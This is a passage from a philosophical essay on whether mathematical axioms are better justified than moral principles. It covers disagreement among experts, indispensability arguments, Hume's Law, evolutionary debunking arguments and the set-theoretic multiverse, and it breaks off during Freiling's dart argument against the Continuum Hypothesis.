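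Bertrand Russell described this way of justifying axioms in a lecture to the Cambridge Mathematical Club on March 9, 1907. He thought we tend to believe the axioms "because we can see that their consequences are true", even though textbooks present the axioms before the theorems. He compared this to how scientists discover general laws. Russell had good reason to distrust self-evidence. Gottlob Frege had based his system of arithmetic on a principle implying that every condition defines a set. That claim sounds more obvious than Replacement, but Russell showed it was false by deriving a contradiction from it.

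Clarke-Doane identifies Russell's method of judging axioms by their consequences with reflective equilibrium. People reason the same way when they reject the principle of always saving the greater number because it would let a doctor cut up a healthy man for his organs. A proof can show that Replacement implies the existence of Boolos's enormous set, but it cannot show whether to accept the set or give up the axiom. Most set theorists accept the set, just as some utilitarians accept conclusions that horrify other people.

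Set theorists even disagree about which consequences are plausible. Kurt Gödel formulated the Axiom of Constructibility, under which every set appears at some stage of a process that adds only sets a formula can define from those already present. It would settle the Continuum Hypothesis and many other questions that the standard axioms leave open. The prevailing view, which goes back to Gödel, is that the axiom must be false because it gives the wrong answers to some of these questions. But Ronald Jensen, a leading expert on its consequences, called it "a very attractive axiom".

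Clarke-Doane contrasts this with a dispute in physics. Mordehai Milgrom denies that dark matter exists and proposes changing the law of gravity instead, but he is trying to explain the same measurements as his opponents. Jensen and his opponents have no agreed measurements to explain. In this respect set theory resembles ethics more than physics. However, physicists rely on mathematics, and this may give some of mathematics support that ethics lacks.

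### Who disagrees about mathematics?

A defender of Rachels could appeal to agreement instead. Perhaps everyone who understands the basic claims of mathematics believes them, while some people understand the claim that murder is wrong but do not believe it.

Clarke-Doane replies that for almost any claim, somebody understands it and rejects it. Hartry Field rejects all claims that numbers exist, for example. It might seem fair to ignore people like Field, who reject a whole subject, but Clarke-Doane also lists dissenters who accept a good deal of mathematics:

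- Boolos doubted that the power set axiom forces itself on us. It says that for every set there is a set of all its subsets, of which {1, 2, 3} has eight. He found the axiom perfectly clear, and thought it reasonable to believe that some sets have no such set of subsets.
- Hermann Weyl, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, rejected the least upper bound principle, on which the usual form of calculus rests. The numbers whose squares are less than 2 have many upper bounds, such as 1.5 and 1.42, and the principle guarantees a smallest one, √2. Weyl objected to defining a number by reference to a collection that already contains it.
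- Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, rejected mathematical induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. Nelson thought this was circular, because the property may itself refer to all the whole numbers, and induction is part of what tells us which things those are.

Clarke-Doane adds that Nelson rejected the axiom that every whole number has a successor. This claim seems too strong, since the system at the start of Nelson's *Predicative Arithmetic* (1986) gives every number a successor. But induction is basic enough that Nelson's doubts about it still support Clarke-Doane's argument.

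Clarke-Doane then distinguishes disagreement across many kinds of claims from disagreement among many people. Mathematicians disagree about claims in set theory, calculus and arithmetic, but their disagreement doesn't seem to involve many people, because hardly anyone has an opinion about the power set axiom, whereas almost everyone has moral opinions.

He argues that the number of people who understand a claim is irrelevant to how self-evident it is. If only 20 people understand a claim and ten of them reject it, it is no more self-evident than a claim that billions understand and half of them reject. He therefore counts only people who have a view. Most mathematicians, he says, care about what follows from the axioms and have no serious view about whether the axioms are true. Among those who do, he reports "notorious disagreement", and he quotes John Bell and Geoffrey Hellman, who compare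 it to religious schism.

He is right that a claim does not become self-evident because few people have heard of it. But his argument depends on how many of the people with a view dissent, and he gives no figure. The examples of Boolos, Weyl and Nelson show that serious people can doubt these axioms, but they do not show that a large share do. People with considered views on the power set axiom are also an unusual group, since many of them probably took up the subject because the axioms puzzled them.

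Thousands of mathematicians use the standard axioms daily without complaint, which seems to be a kind of acceptance. Clarke-Doane answered a similar point in a 2009 exchange on Brian Leiter's blog, arguing that a mathematician may find these axioms convenient and still think that a rival system, such as W. V. Quine's New Foundations, is more likely to be true. That is possible, but nobody seems to know how many mathematicians think so.

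Clarke-Doane also argues that disagreement undermines self-evidence more in mathematics than in ethics. Moral opinions often go with religion and personal interests, which can explain why people hold them, while Weyl had nothing to gain from doubting the least upper bound principle. His dissent may well count for more than that of a million people defending the morals they grew up with. But careful experts disagree in ethics too, so this does not make the two subjects equal.

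A last resort is to say that anyone who understands the axioms ought to believe them, whether or not they do. Clarke-Doane objects that, without some further difference between mathematics and morality, this assumes that mathematics has a special status.

### What the dissenters still accept

Boolos, Weyl and Nelson all accepted that 7 is prime. Clarke-Doane knows of nobody who rejects this except people who reject mathematics as a whole. Likewise, he knows of nobody who denies that burning babies for fun is wrong except people who reject morality as a whole. He also thinks that neither claim helps much in choosing a theory. The number 7 is prime in both Nelson's arithmetic and the standard one, just as Kantians and utilitarians agree that torture for fun is wrong.

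We may be as certain that torture for fun is wrong as we are that 7 is prime, but the claim about 7 comes with a method for checking it. Someone who doubts it can try dividing 7 by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the same method works for any other number. Being certain that torture for fun is wrong does not tell us how to decide whether to torture a terrorist who has hidden a bomb. By calculating, mathematicians of every school can agree on an unlimited number of particular truths, including many that nobody would have guessed.

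Clarke-Doane could reply that no amount of division justifies a belief in infinite sets. This is true, so it matters how much of mathematics depends on the axioms in dispute. Logicians have studied this since the 1970s in reverse mathematics, a field Harvey Friedman founded. They look for the weakest axioms that prove a given theorem, then confirm the result by working backwards, deriving the axioms from the theorem with only a very weak system as background.

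One such theorem is that a sequence of numbers that keeps rising but never passes some fixed number, such as 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on, must approach a definite number. Proving it requires axioms that prove nothing about whole numbers beyond what the Peano axioms already prove. Weyl accepted this theorem, which is a restricted form of the least upper bound principle, so he could keep most of the calculus that engineers use. Even weaker axioms are enough to prove that a continuous curve between two endpoints has a highest point.

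Nelson's doubts reach further, because they affect Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. For any number n, the proof uses the product of all the numbers up to n, which grows very quickly and already has 2,568 digits when n is 1,000. In an arithmetic as weak as Nelson's, nobody can prove that this product exists for every n. But in 1988 Jeff Paris, Alan Wilkie and Alan Woods proved Euclid's theorem another way, in a system of about this strength that does not even prove that 2ⁿ always exists.

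A few theorems outside set theory do need the stronger axioms. In one kind of infinite game, two players take turns choosing the digits of an endless decimal, and the first player wins if the resulting number belongs to a set fixed in advance. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that one player always has a winning strategy if the set is Borel, as nearly every set of numbers in ordinary mathematics is. Friedman had already shown that any proof of this from the standard axioms must use Replacement.

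Most of the mathematics that people learn at school or use at work can be proved from axioms that Weyl would have accepted. Clarke-Doane's comparison between mathematical axioms and moral principles is therefore much weaker for arithmetic. It is strongest for the higher parts of set theory, where an axiom such as Replacement may be no better justified than one of Kant's moral principles.

Weyl and his opponents can prove their shared theorems from axioms that both sides accept. Rival moral theories also agree about many ordinary cases, so Clarke-Doane could claim that ethics has a secure core too. But Kantians and utilitarians reach the same verdict on an ordinary broken promise from different premises, and they can't use that agreement to work out what to do when keeping a promise would lead to someone's death.

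### How much do philosophers disagree?

In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers about their views, and 1,785 of the 7,685 they invited completed the survey. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Most of the respondents not counted in those shares gave some other reply.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
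| Which general theory of ethics is right? (more than one answer allowed) | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Should you divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Should you push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will kill five? | Yes 22%, no 56% |
| Is abortion in the first three months permissible? | Yes 82%, no 13% |
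| Is capital punishment permissible? | Yes 18%, no 75% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat? | Yes 48%, no 45% |
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | Yes 38%, no 42% |
| Is the Continuum Hypothesis definitely true or definitely false? | Yes 38%, no 29% |

Deontologists such as Kant judge acts by duties or rules, consequentialists such as utilitarians judge them by results, and virtue ethicists start from good character. No theory has a majority among the philosophers surveyed. They agree far more about capital punishment and abortion, which supports Ralph Wedgwood's claim that philosophers' moral disagreements are mostly about first principles. Eating meat is an exception, though, and it is an ordinary case. Most of the respondents worked in the United States or Britain, so some of the agreement may come from shared politics rather than moral insight.

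The two questions about mathematics divided philosophers about as much as the question about moral theories, but neither was about whether a particular axiom is true. Fewer than 500 people answered the question about the Continuum Hypothesis, and they were philosophers rather than working mathematicians. The survey therefore cannot show whether Clarke-Doane is right about the proportion of experts who reject standard axioms.

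Philosophers also seem to change their minds slowly. Among those who answered both this survey and an earlier one in 2009, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points. This fits Leiter's observation that lifelong Kantians do not become utilitarians, although conversions in opposite directions would cancel out in these figures.

### Does disagreement show that there are no moral truths?

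The argument from disagreement dates back to antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that people call the same thing good and bad and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. In a passage that Leiter (2015) quoted on his blog, Alex Rosenberg suggests that mathematicians may have a special sense for mathematical truths, since they agree that they know many of them for certain. But he finds it hard to believe in a similar moral sense when even experts disagree about morality.

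Leiter (2009) thinks the persistence of disagreement is what matters. In the exchange with Clarke-Doane, he pointed out that set theory was only about 140 years old and seemed to have settled many of its basic questions. He asked whether ethics had settled any question about what makes acts right since the 1870s, or even the 1670s. He added that moral debates soon turn into accusations of corruption and obtuseness.

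Clarke-Doane replied that debates about axioms can become hostile too, and that members of an email list on the foundations of mathematics had more than once needed reminders to be civil. More importantly, he said that set theorists have mainly learned what follows from which axioms. Philosophers could likewise formalise every moral theory and learn everything that follows from each, and still not know which is true.

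This is a good answer about set theory, but it understates progress in mathematics. Clarke-Doane treats any dispute that a proof can settle as a dispute about logic, and so leaves out most of what mathematicians argue about and eventually agree on. Mathematicians can settle these disputes because they share axioms, whether or not the axioms are self-evident, while moral philosophers have no shared axioms to work from.

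In his comment on Leiter's essay for the National Humanities Center, Wedgwood questioned how deeply philosophers disagree about ethics. A philosopher might give one theory a 40% chance of being true and two rivals 30% each. She would defend the first theory in print even though she thinks it is probably false. If many philosophers are like her, their publications exaggerate how much they disagree, but they still have not found out which theory is true.

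*How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (Enoch, 2009) replies to the argument from disagreement on behalf of moral realists. The ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we reject it, but the Greeks may have been mistaken, so the disagreement doesn't show that slavery is neither right nor wrong. G. E. Moore's example of a man who adds a sum wrongly makes the same point. A mistake in a sum usually has an obvious explanation, such as a slip of attention, and Enoch accepts that realists must also explain why so many people make moral mistakes.

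Enoch offers several explanations for moral disagreement, including complicated questions, careless reasoning and a failure to imagine other people's lives, but he emphasizes self-interest most. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we ought to give away nearly all our money to relieve famine. If they are right, almost everyone in a rich country is doing something terrible, so people have a strong motive to reject the argument. Mathematicians seldom have such a stake in whether a conjecture is a theorem, which may be why they disagree less. Enoch adds that it would have been astonishing if slaveholders in the American South had thought slavery wrong while Northerners defended it.

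Self-interest explains the slaveholders' views well. It is a weaker reply to Leiter, whose examples are philosophers who spent their lives thinking about ethics and had little to gain from siding with Kant or the utilitarians. Enoch can still say that the questions are hard, and the disputes about set theory support this reply. Weyl and Boolos had no obvious interest in doubting the axioms, and long study did not bring them to agree with their colleagues, so experts can disagree persistently about foundations even when they have nothing personal at stake.

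Leiter's argument may also apply to itself. In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch observes that philosophers disagree about whether disagreement undermines objectivity, so anyone who thinks it does seems bound to doubt that conclusion too. Leiter answers that this dispute is recent, and that people who make a living from moral theory have an obvious motive to resist his view. But this second reply appeals to self-interest, and Enoch uses the same kind of explanation to defend moral truth.

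## Can facts about the world support or undermine mathematical and moral beliefs?

Disputes about which axioms are self-evident would matter less if observation could test the axioms. Gilbert Harman, comparing promises with 5 + 7 = 12, suggests that observation indirectly tests mathematics but not ethics. In one of his examples, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of what she saw is that a proton went past, so her observation supports the physics behind her judgement. In another, you turn a corner, find children setting fire to a cat, and see at once that this is wrong. Harman thinks your upbringing is enough to explain this reaction and your other moral convictions.

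Numbers do appear in the physicist's explanation, for instance when she calculates how a magnetic field bends the proton's path. Clarke-Doane reads Harman's contrast as an argument with three premises:

1. Our best scientific theories include mathematical claims, and these are about things that exist independently of us.
2. If our best scientific theories include a claim, observation gives us some reason to believe it.
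3. Our best scientific theories include no moral claims.

### Does science need numbers?

The two premises that favour mathematics make up the Quine–Putnam indispensability argument. W. V. O. Quine thought scientists have the same reason to accept numbers as to accept atoms, because both simplify the laws of experience. Hilary Putnam added that it is dishonest to rely on numbers every day and then deny that they exist.

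Philosophers often illustrate the argument with cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years. Some biologists think these cycles help the insects avoid predators. A predator whose numbers peak every four years would meet every generation of a 12-year cicada, but only one in four generations of a 13-year cicada. Because 13 is prime, the peaks of a predator with any other cycle between one and 13 years would also coincide with few generations. If these biologists are right, a fact about prime numbers helps to explain the length of the cicadas' cycles.

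Hartry Field replied that science could do without numbers, though he accepted that current theories use them as convenient shorthand. Instead of saying that a shelf is four times as long as a ruler, we can lay the ruler end to end along the shelf until it reaches the far end. In 1980 Field reformulated Newton's theory of gravity in roughly this way, replacing numerical coordinates with relations between points, such as one point lying between two others. He thought this gave a better explanation as well as a more economical one. Numbers do not cause the moon to move, so if we could explain its orbit only by mentioning them, the explanation's success would seem "rather like magic". Philosophers still dispute whether his method extends to quantum mechanics.

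Clarke-Doane also doubts that observation supports everything a theory mentions. Physicists demand evidence before they accept a new particle, but not before they introduce a new function. The philosopher Elliott Sober explains this by pointing out that evidence supports a theory against its rivals, which usually share its mathematics. For example, measurements of starlight during the 1919 eclipse favoured Einstein's theory of gravity over Newton's. Both theories use calculus, so the measurements did not support calculus over an alternative.

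Even if the indispensability argument works, it covers only part of mathematics. Science almost certainly does not need the Axiom of Replacement, and Quine dismissed the higher parts of set theory as "mathematical recreation". Observation therefore supports arithmetic and most of calculus, which even Weyl accepted, but provides little evidence about the axioms that experts dispute.

Some moral realists answer Harman by offering moral explanations. Nicholas Sturgeon suggested that the badness of slavery helps explain why people came to oppose it. But historians can explain that opposition by citing whippings and the sale of children away from their parents, and it is hard to see what "and this was bad" adds. The cicada explanation is much harder to replace. Clarke-Doane warns against arguing that moral facts explain nothing because they cause nothing, since numbers cause nothing either. He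 still thinks Harman is probably right that moral claims play no part in our best explanations.

Clarke-Doane (2015) points out in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* that the consequence is fairly modest. Someone who believes physics has a reason to believe in numbers, but no similar reason to believe in moral truths. This would refute moral realism only if a belief had to help explain observations to be justified. Many moral realists deny that, and they never relied on moral truths to explain observations.

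### Can an "is" entail an "ought"?

Facts might support moral conclusions more directly, by entailing them. In 1739 David Hume complained that writers on morality begin with claims about what is the case and suddenly switch to claims about what ought to be, without explaining the switch. Philosophers now use "Hume's Law" for the thesis that no set of purely descriptive premises entails a normative conclusion.

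In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior seemed to refute it. His argument works with the sentence "tea is popular or promises ought to be kept", which appears in two simple arguments:

- Tea is popular. Therefore, tea is popular or promises ought to be kept.
- Tea is popular or promises ought to be kept. Tea is not popular. Therefore, promises ought to be kept.

Both arguments are valid, so Hume's Law seems to fail whether or not the "or" sentence is normative. If it is normative, the argument that ends with it goes from a descriptive premise to a normative conclusion. If it is not, the argument that starts with it goes from two descriptive premises to the conclusion that promises ought to be kept.

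Nobody could use this trick to establish a duty, since a person who accepts the "or" sentence only because tea is popular must give it up on learning that tea is unpopular. But Prior's dilemma shows that Hume's Law needs a more careful statement, and Gillian Russell states and proves one in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022).

Russell uses a standard logic for "ought" in which some possible worlds, or complete ways that things could be, count as ideal. "Promises ought to be kept" is true if people keep their promises in every ideal world. She then imagines changing which worlds are ideal while leaving all other facts alone. If such a change could make a true sentence false, the sentence is normative. "Tea is popular" is descriptive because changing which worlds are ideal doesn't affect how much tea people drink.

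Her theorem is that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if, whenever the premises are true, no change of ideals would make the conclusion false. To prove this, suppose the premises are true and some change of ideals would make the conclusion false. The premises stay true after the change because they are descriptive. So the premises can be true while the conclusion is false, and the argument is invalid.

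Prior's "or" sentence is normative by this test. If tea is unpopular, the sentence is true only because people keep their promises in every ideal world, and it becomes false if a world full of broken promises counts as ideal. The argument that uses the sentence as a premise therefore does not have purely descriptive premises. The argument that derives it from the popularity of tea falls under the exception, because no change of ideals can make the sentence false while tea is popular.

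The exception also covers more interesting arguments. If "ought" implies "can", and a doctor cannot save all six patients, then it is not true that she ought to save all six. The premise about what she can do is descriptive and the conclusion is normative, but the conclusion follows because no choice of ideal worlds could include an impossible one. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, gives a stranger example, that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". What is true in every world is true in every ideal one, so in this logic it is obligatory that 7 is prime. This is an odd use of "obligatory", but the example shows why Hume's Law needs an exception.

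Russell's theorem requires that logic alone place almost no limits on which worlds are ideal. If a utilitarian thinks "right" simply means "producing the most happiness", then on that view facts about happiness settle what is right, and the ideals cannot change unless those facts do. The theorem means that this definition of "right" has to count as an extra premise, which other people can reject, but it does not refute the utilitarian.

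### Does mathematics face a similar barrier?

Russell proves the same kind of theorem for several other inferences. Premises about particular things do not entail a conclusion about everything, and premises about the past do not entail one about the future, again with exceptions. In *Barriers to Entailment*, a 2025 review of her book, Charles Pigden concluded that Hume's Law gives no support to the view that values are not facts. Past sunrises do not entail that the sun will rise tomorrow, but nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tomorrow.

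Pigden had earlier defended an even broader barrier, under which premises that do not mention hedgehogs never entail a substantial conclusion about hedgehogs. The same reasoning seems to apply to numbers. Logicians can restate "There are two moons of Mars" without mentioning numbers, as "There is a moon of Mars, there is a different one, and there are no others." This could be true even if Field is right that numbers do not exist. So facts about moons do not entail that there is a number 2, let alone that there are infinitely many primes.

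Neither mathematics nor ethics follows by logic from descriptions of the physical world, but they differ in what else can support them. Scientists draw conclusions about tomorrow's sunrise from the theory that best explains past sunrises, and Quine thought they could draw conclusions about numbers in a similar way. If Harman is right, moral beliefs can't be supported this way, and moral realists must rely on intuition and reflective equilibrium.

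### Why would our beliefs match the truth?

Facts can also count against a belief, for example by suggesting that we would have held it whether or not it was true. In 1973 Paul Benacerraf raised a problem of this kind for mathematical realism. We know that it is raining because the rain affects us, for instance by making us wet. The number 2 cannot affect anyone, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that it is prime.

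Benacerraf assumed that knowledge requires a causal connection, which many philosophers now deny. Field's 1989 version drops this assumption. Field grants that numbers exist, that standard mathematics is true of them, and that mathematicians have good reasons for their beliefs, but he asks why the beliefs and the facts agree so well. He compares the mathematician to someone whose beliefs about daily events in a remote village in Nepal are nearly all true, although nothing connects that person to the village. Field thinks that if the match seems impossible in principle to explain, this undermines the beliefs. He does not demand an actual explanation, because people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone knew how eyes work.

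The philosopher Mark Colyvan thinks Quine answered this reliability challenge, since scientists test their whole system of beliefs, including the mathematics, against observation. Clarke-Doane replies that this confuses two tasks, justifying our beliefs and explaining why they are reliable. A visitor to Nepal could confirm that the stranger's reports were true, and so justify believing them, without knowing how the stranger got them right. The success of physics may likewise justify believing in numbers without explaining how people came to have true beliefs about them.

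Clarke-Doane's distinction is sound, but the example also suggests that a missing explanation can be less damaging when a belief is justified. If visitors had confirmed the reports for years, we would probably keep believing them while we looked for an explanation. Arithmetic may be in a similar position, if its success in science confirms it. The Axiom of Replacement and moral principles are not in this position, because observation does not confirm them.

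### The evolutionary argument against moral realism

J. L. Mackie raised a related problem for ethics in 1977. If values existed independently of us, perhaps as something like Plato's Forms, philosophers would have to explain how anyone could detect them. Sharon Street has since developed the challenge using evolution. People tend to think they have special duties to their children, and ancestors who felt this way probably left more descendants. This explains the belief whether or not such duties exist. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs work "even if there are no moral facts at all".

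Street thinks this leaves the moral realist with two bad options. One is to say that evolution had nothing to do with moral truth, but then it would be an astonishing coincidence if evolution had led us to true moral beliefs. The other is to say that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, but biologists can explain our moral attitudes more simply by their effects on survival and reproduction.

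Charles Darwin wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Such people would presumably be as confident of their morals as we are of ours.

People who use evolutionary arguments to undermine moral beliefs usually think that these arguments don't undermine mathematical ones. Richard Joyce argues that nobody can explain how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors without assuming that it is true. Suppose one lion goes into a cave, then another, and later one leaves. Someone who concluded that there were two lions inside will stay away longer than someone who thinks the cave is now empty. Her belief seems to have helped her because it was true.

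Clarke-Doane's article *Morality and Mathematics* (2012) argues that the evolutionary challenge to moral realism applies equally to mathematical realism. An ancestor outside a cave with two lions in it needs to know that there is a lion inside and also a different lion. That is a fact about lions, and it can be stated without numbers. The lions would be just as dangerous if the number 2 did not exist. Evolution can therefore explain why people count lions correctly without explaining how they came to know about a realm of numbers.

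Joyce's contrast at least shows that elementary arithmetic is closely connected to facts that our ancestors had to get right. No similar fact seems to support the belief that we have duties to our children. Ancestors who neglected their children would have left fewer descendants, but that fact about reproduction implies nothing about duty without a moral premise.

David Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution pushes creatures towards beliefs that help them survive, so if he is right, it also tends to push them towards believing that good things are good, and the match between belief and truth is no longer a coincidence. Critics object that Enoch assumes a moral truth in order to explain our knowledge of moral truths. But scientists also rely on their eyes when they explain how eyes work, and Field's challenge explicitly grants that the beliefs in question are true.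 Enoch's explanation is therefore a fair answer to Field, though it will not persuade someone who wants an independent reason to think that survival is good.

### Does it help that moral claims are about people?

Clarke-Doane has pointed out a difference between mathematics and ethics that seems to favour ethics. The sentence "2 is prime" is about a number, and numbers have no effect on anything, whereas "It was wrong of him to stay at home" is about a man and what he did, which other people can observe. The moral realist still has to explain how we know that the act was wrong, but not how we make contact with a peculiar moral object.

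A sceptic may answer that the wrongness of an act still causes nothing. Clarke-Doane replies with the example of a restaurant. Physicists and biologists do not seem to need the property of being a restaurant to explain anything, since they can mention the stove, the waiters and the money instead. Yet nobody finds it mysterious that people can recognise restaurants.

One reason is that whether a place is a restaurant depends on things that do affect us. If the diner on the corner had not been a restaurant, people would not have paid to eat there, and passers-by would not have believed it was one. But moral properties seem to depend on ordinary facts in the same way. If the friend had cancelled the move, it would not have been wrong to stay at home, and nobody would have thought it was.

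However, someone who knows all about the stove, the waiters and the bills but denies that the diner is a restaurant probably doesn't understand the word "restaurant", whereas someone who knows every fact about a broken promise but denies that it was wrong may understand "wrong" perfectly well. Street's argument has force because the meaning of "wrong" allows almost anything to have been wrong, so it would be surprising if evolution had led us to the right answer.

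Clarke-Doane thinks even this difference is only apparent. Some metaphysicians deny that restaurants exist because they think only particles exist and never combine to form larger things. Their view may be false, but it is coherent. So the meanings of words alone do not let us infer from facts about particles that there are restaurants, just as they do not let us infer that anything is wrong. If that undermined moral beliefs, it would also undermine the belief that there is a restaurant on the corner.

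The comparison with restaurants is less reassuring than it first appears. Metaphysicians who deny that restaurants exist still agree with everyone else about where particles are arranged in a restaurant-like way, so their denial doesn't change where they would direct someone to eat. Kantians and utilitarians, however, can agree on all the facts of a case and still disagree about which act is wrong. Clarke-Doane argues that any doubt about which things have a property can be rephrased as a doubt about whether the property exists, so we should accept both doubts or neither. But people have many live alternatives to their own moral principles and hardly any to their usual way of identifying restaurants.

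His observation therefore helps the moral realist with Benacerraf's original problem, because we can perceive the acts we judge but not numbers. It helps much less with Street's problem, because seeing that someone broke a promise does not explain how we know that breaking promises is wrong.

### Could our moral beliefs easily have been false?

Clarke-Doane also asks when information about a belief's origins would undermine the belief. He considers two tests. A belief is sensitive if we would not have held it had it been false, and it is safe if it could not easily have been false. A belief formed by reading a stopped clock that happens to show the right time fails both tests.

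Street and Joyce suggest that moral beliefs are not sensitive, because we would have held the same ones if there had been no moral truths. But moral realists usually think that basic moral truths are necessary, as mathematical truths are. If torturing people for fun is necessarily wrong, there is no possible situation in which our belief that it is wrong would be mistaken. Debunkers answer that we can at least conceive of the moral truth being different. Clarke-Doane replies that beliefs about rocks also fail by this standard, because we would still believe in rocks if, as some metaphysicians think, only particles existed.

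Safety depends on how easily our beliefs could have been different. Street's argument seems to help her opponents here, because if evolution made it almost inevitable that parents would think it good to care for their children, they could not easily have believed otherwise. If that belief is also necessarily true, they could not easily have been wrong about it.

Clarke-Doane concludes that debunkers need to do more than explain our moral beliefs without assuming that those beliefs are true. He proposes a principle called Modal Security, which holds that information can undermine a belief only if it gives us some reason to doubt that the belief is both sensitive and safe. *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* (2014) makes the related demand that debunkers provide evidence that we are probably mistaken. If a wall looks green to you, the mere possibility that you are misperceiving it is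 no reason for doubt, but an optometrist's report that your colour vision is faulty would be.

The case for safety is much stronger for some moral beliefs than for others. Human beings could not easily have evolved to be like hive-bees, but a child born in a slaveholding family in 1800 could easily have grown up to think slavery acceptable. Clarke-Doane allows that a cultural history, or disagreement, might undermine moral beliefs in this way. But in a 2012 exchange with Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong, he argued that if our core moral beliefs are safe, our other moral beliefs are as safe as beliefs about any subject. This is hard to accept for beliefs that vary so much with upbringing, unless beliefs about other subjects are less safe than they seem.

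Set theorists face a similar problem, since they might easily have settled on different axioms. Pluralists about mathematics answer that those axioms would also have been true, but of different objects.

A more basic worry is that a belief can pass both tests and still match the truth by luck. Suppose someone who has never heard of π builds a machine that can print only one string of a thousand digits, which happens to be the first thousand digits of π. The machine could not easily have printed anything else, and π could not have been different, so the output was bound to be correct. We would still want to know why the digits match. Someone who knew how the machine was built but could not calculate π would have no reason to trust it.

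Clarke-Doane could answer that this person has no right to assume that the output is correct, whereas Field's challenge starts by granting that our beliefs are true. He says much the same about an astrologer who claims that astrological truths are necessary and that astrologers could not easily have believed otherwise. He suggests that such a case shows we should not have granted the truth of astrology. A critic of moral realism may want to say the same about morality. Sharon Berry, in *Coincidence Avoidance and Formulating the Access Problem*, thinks the challenge should rest on a more general rule, that we should avoid theories that leave coincidences unexplained. That seems closer to what troubles people about the machine and about moral realism.

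### A way out that may work only for mathematics

Berry (2018), in *(Probably) Not Companions in Guilt*, argues that mathematicians have a promising explanation for their reliability that moral realists cannot use. Mathematicians are free to study almost any logically coherent structure. For example, they could study the whole numbers without 17, as long as they specified a new value for 8 + 9. Their claims about that structure could be true without making our claims about the ordinary whole numbers false.

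This makes the match between belief and truth much less surprising. Mathematicians only have to avoid describing incoherent structures, rather than find the one correct structure among countless coherent ones. Berry thinks their ability to do this can be explained, and it does seem less mysterious than contact with a realm of numbers. Experience gives us constant practice in logic, because whatever actually happens is coherent, and people who infer that a cave is empty when it contains a lion soon discover their mistake.

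The explanation is compatible with realism about the twin prime conjecture. Berry holds that once mathematicians have settled on the ordinary whole numbers, they cannot decide the conjecture by tossing a coin.

Moral realists cannot accept alternatives so readily. Suppose another community, whose moral views are perfectly coherent, blames people for keeping promises and praises them for breaking them. A realist will say that this community is mistaken about what is wrong, and will not accept that it is right about some other property that matters just as much. Coherence therefore rules out very few of the moral views people might have held, and the realist still has to explain how we found the correct one.

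Berry concludes that a person can accept mathematical realism and reject moral realism without hypocrisy, but she leaves two possibilities open. Someone may find a different explanation of moral knowledge that has no counterpart in mathematics. Or a follower of Kant may show that only one moral outlook is fully coherent, in which case knowledge of logic would be enough for ethics too. According to Berry's *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, Clarke-Doane has also come to think that pluralism can plausibly answer the challenge in mathematics, while traditional moral realists have no such answer.

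## When people disagree about axioms or morals, can both sides be right?

Mathematicians have already had to accept rival axioms once, in geometry. Euclid assumed the parallel postulate, which textbooks usually state as the claim that, given a line and a point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first line. For two thousand years mathematicians tried to prove this from Euclid's other assumptions. In the nineteenth century they discovered that no such proof is possible.

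Hyperbolic geometry can be modelled inside an ordinary circle. The points inside the circle are the whole of space, and a "line" is either a diameter or an arc that meets the circle at right angles at both ends. With a suitable way of measuring distance, all of Euclid's assumptions are true of these "lines" except the parallel postulate, which is false because infinitely many "lines" through a given point can miss another "line". If hyperbolic geometry contained a contradiction, replacing "line" with "diameter or arc" throughout would produce a contradiction in Euclid's own geometry. So hyperbolic geometry is consistent if Euclid's is.

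The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in Euclid's geometry and to less than that in hyperbolic geometry. A pure mathematician does not have to choose between these theorems, since they are about different structures. Physicists do have to choose a geometry for the space we live in, but they can use measurements to decide. Clarke-Doane thinks a dispute about the Axiom of Choice is like the pure mathematician's case. Some structures satisfy the axiom and others do not, so neither side has to be mistaken.

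### Many universes of sets

*The set-theoretic multiverse* (Hamkins, 2011) develops the comparison with geometry in detail. Hamkins, a set theorist, thinks there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe of sets. He is a realist about these universes, because he holds that they exist regardless of what anyone thinks about them.

Hamkins's main evidence is forcing, the method Paul Cohen invented to show that the standard axioms cannot prove the Continuum Hypothesis. Forcing starts from one universe of sets and adds a new set to it, much as mathematicians once added a square root of −1 to the ordinary numbers. People who believe in a single universe have to say that the new set does not really exist. Hamkins points out that mathematicians used to say the same about the square root of −1.

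Set theorists can use forcing to get from any universe to one where the Continuum Hypothesis is true and to another where it is false. Hamkins concludes that the hypothesis is no longer an open problem, because set theorists know in great detail where it holds and where it fails.

He also predicts that set theorists will never settle the hypothesis the way they had hoped, by finding an obviously true axiom that implies an answer. They now have long experience of both kinds of universe, so once they see that an axiom excludes one kind, it will stop seeming obvious to them.

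Hamkins illustrates this with an argument that Chris Freiling published in 1986. If the Continuum Hypothesis is true, the real numbers can be ordered so that each has no more numbers before it than there are whole numbers. Freiling imagines throwing two darts at random at a line. Once the first lands, the second is almost certain to miss every number that comes before the first one's in this order, because those numbers take up no length. The order of the throws should not matter, so the first dart should also miss the numbers that come before the second one's. But of any two different numbers, one must come before the other, so Freiling concluded that the Continuum Hypothesis is false.

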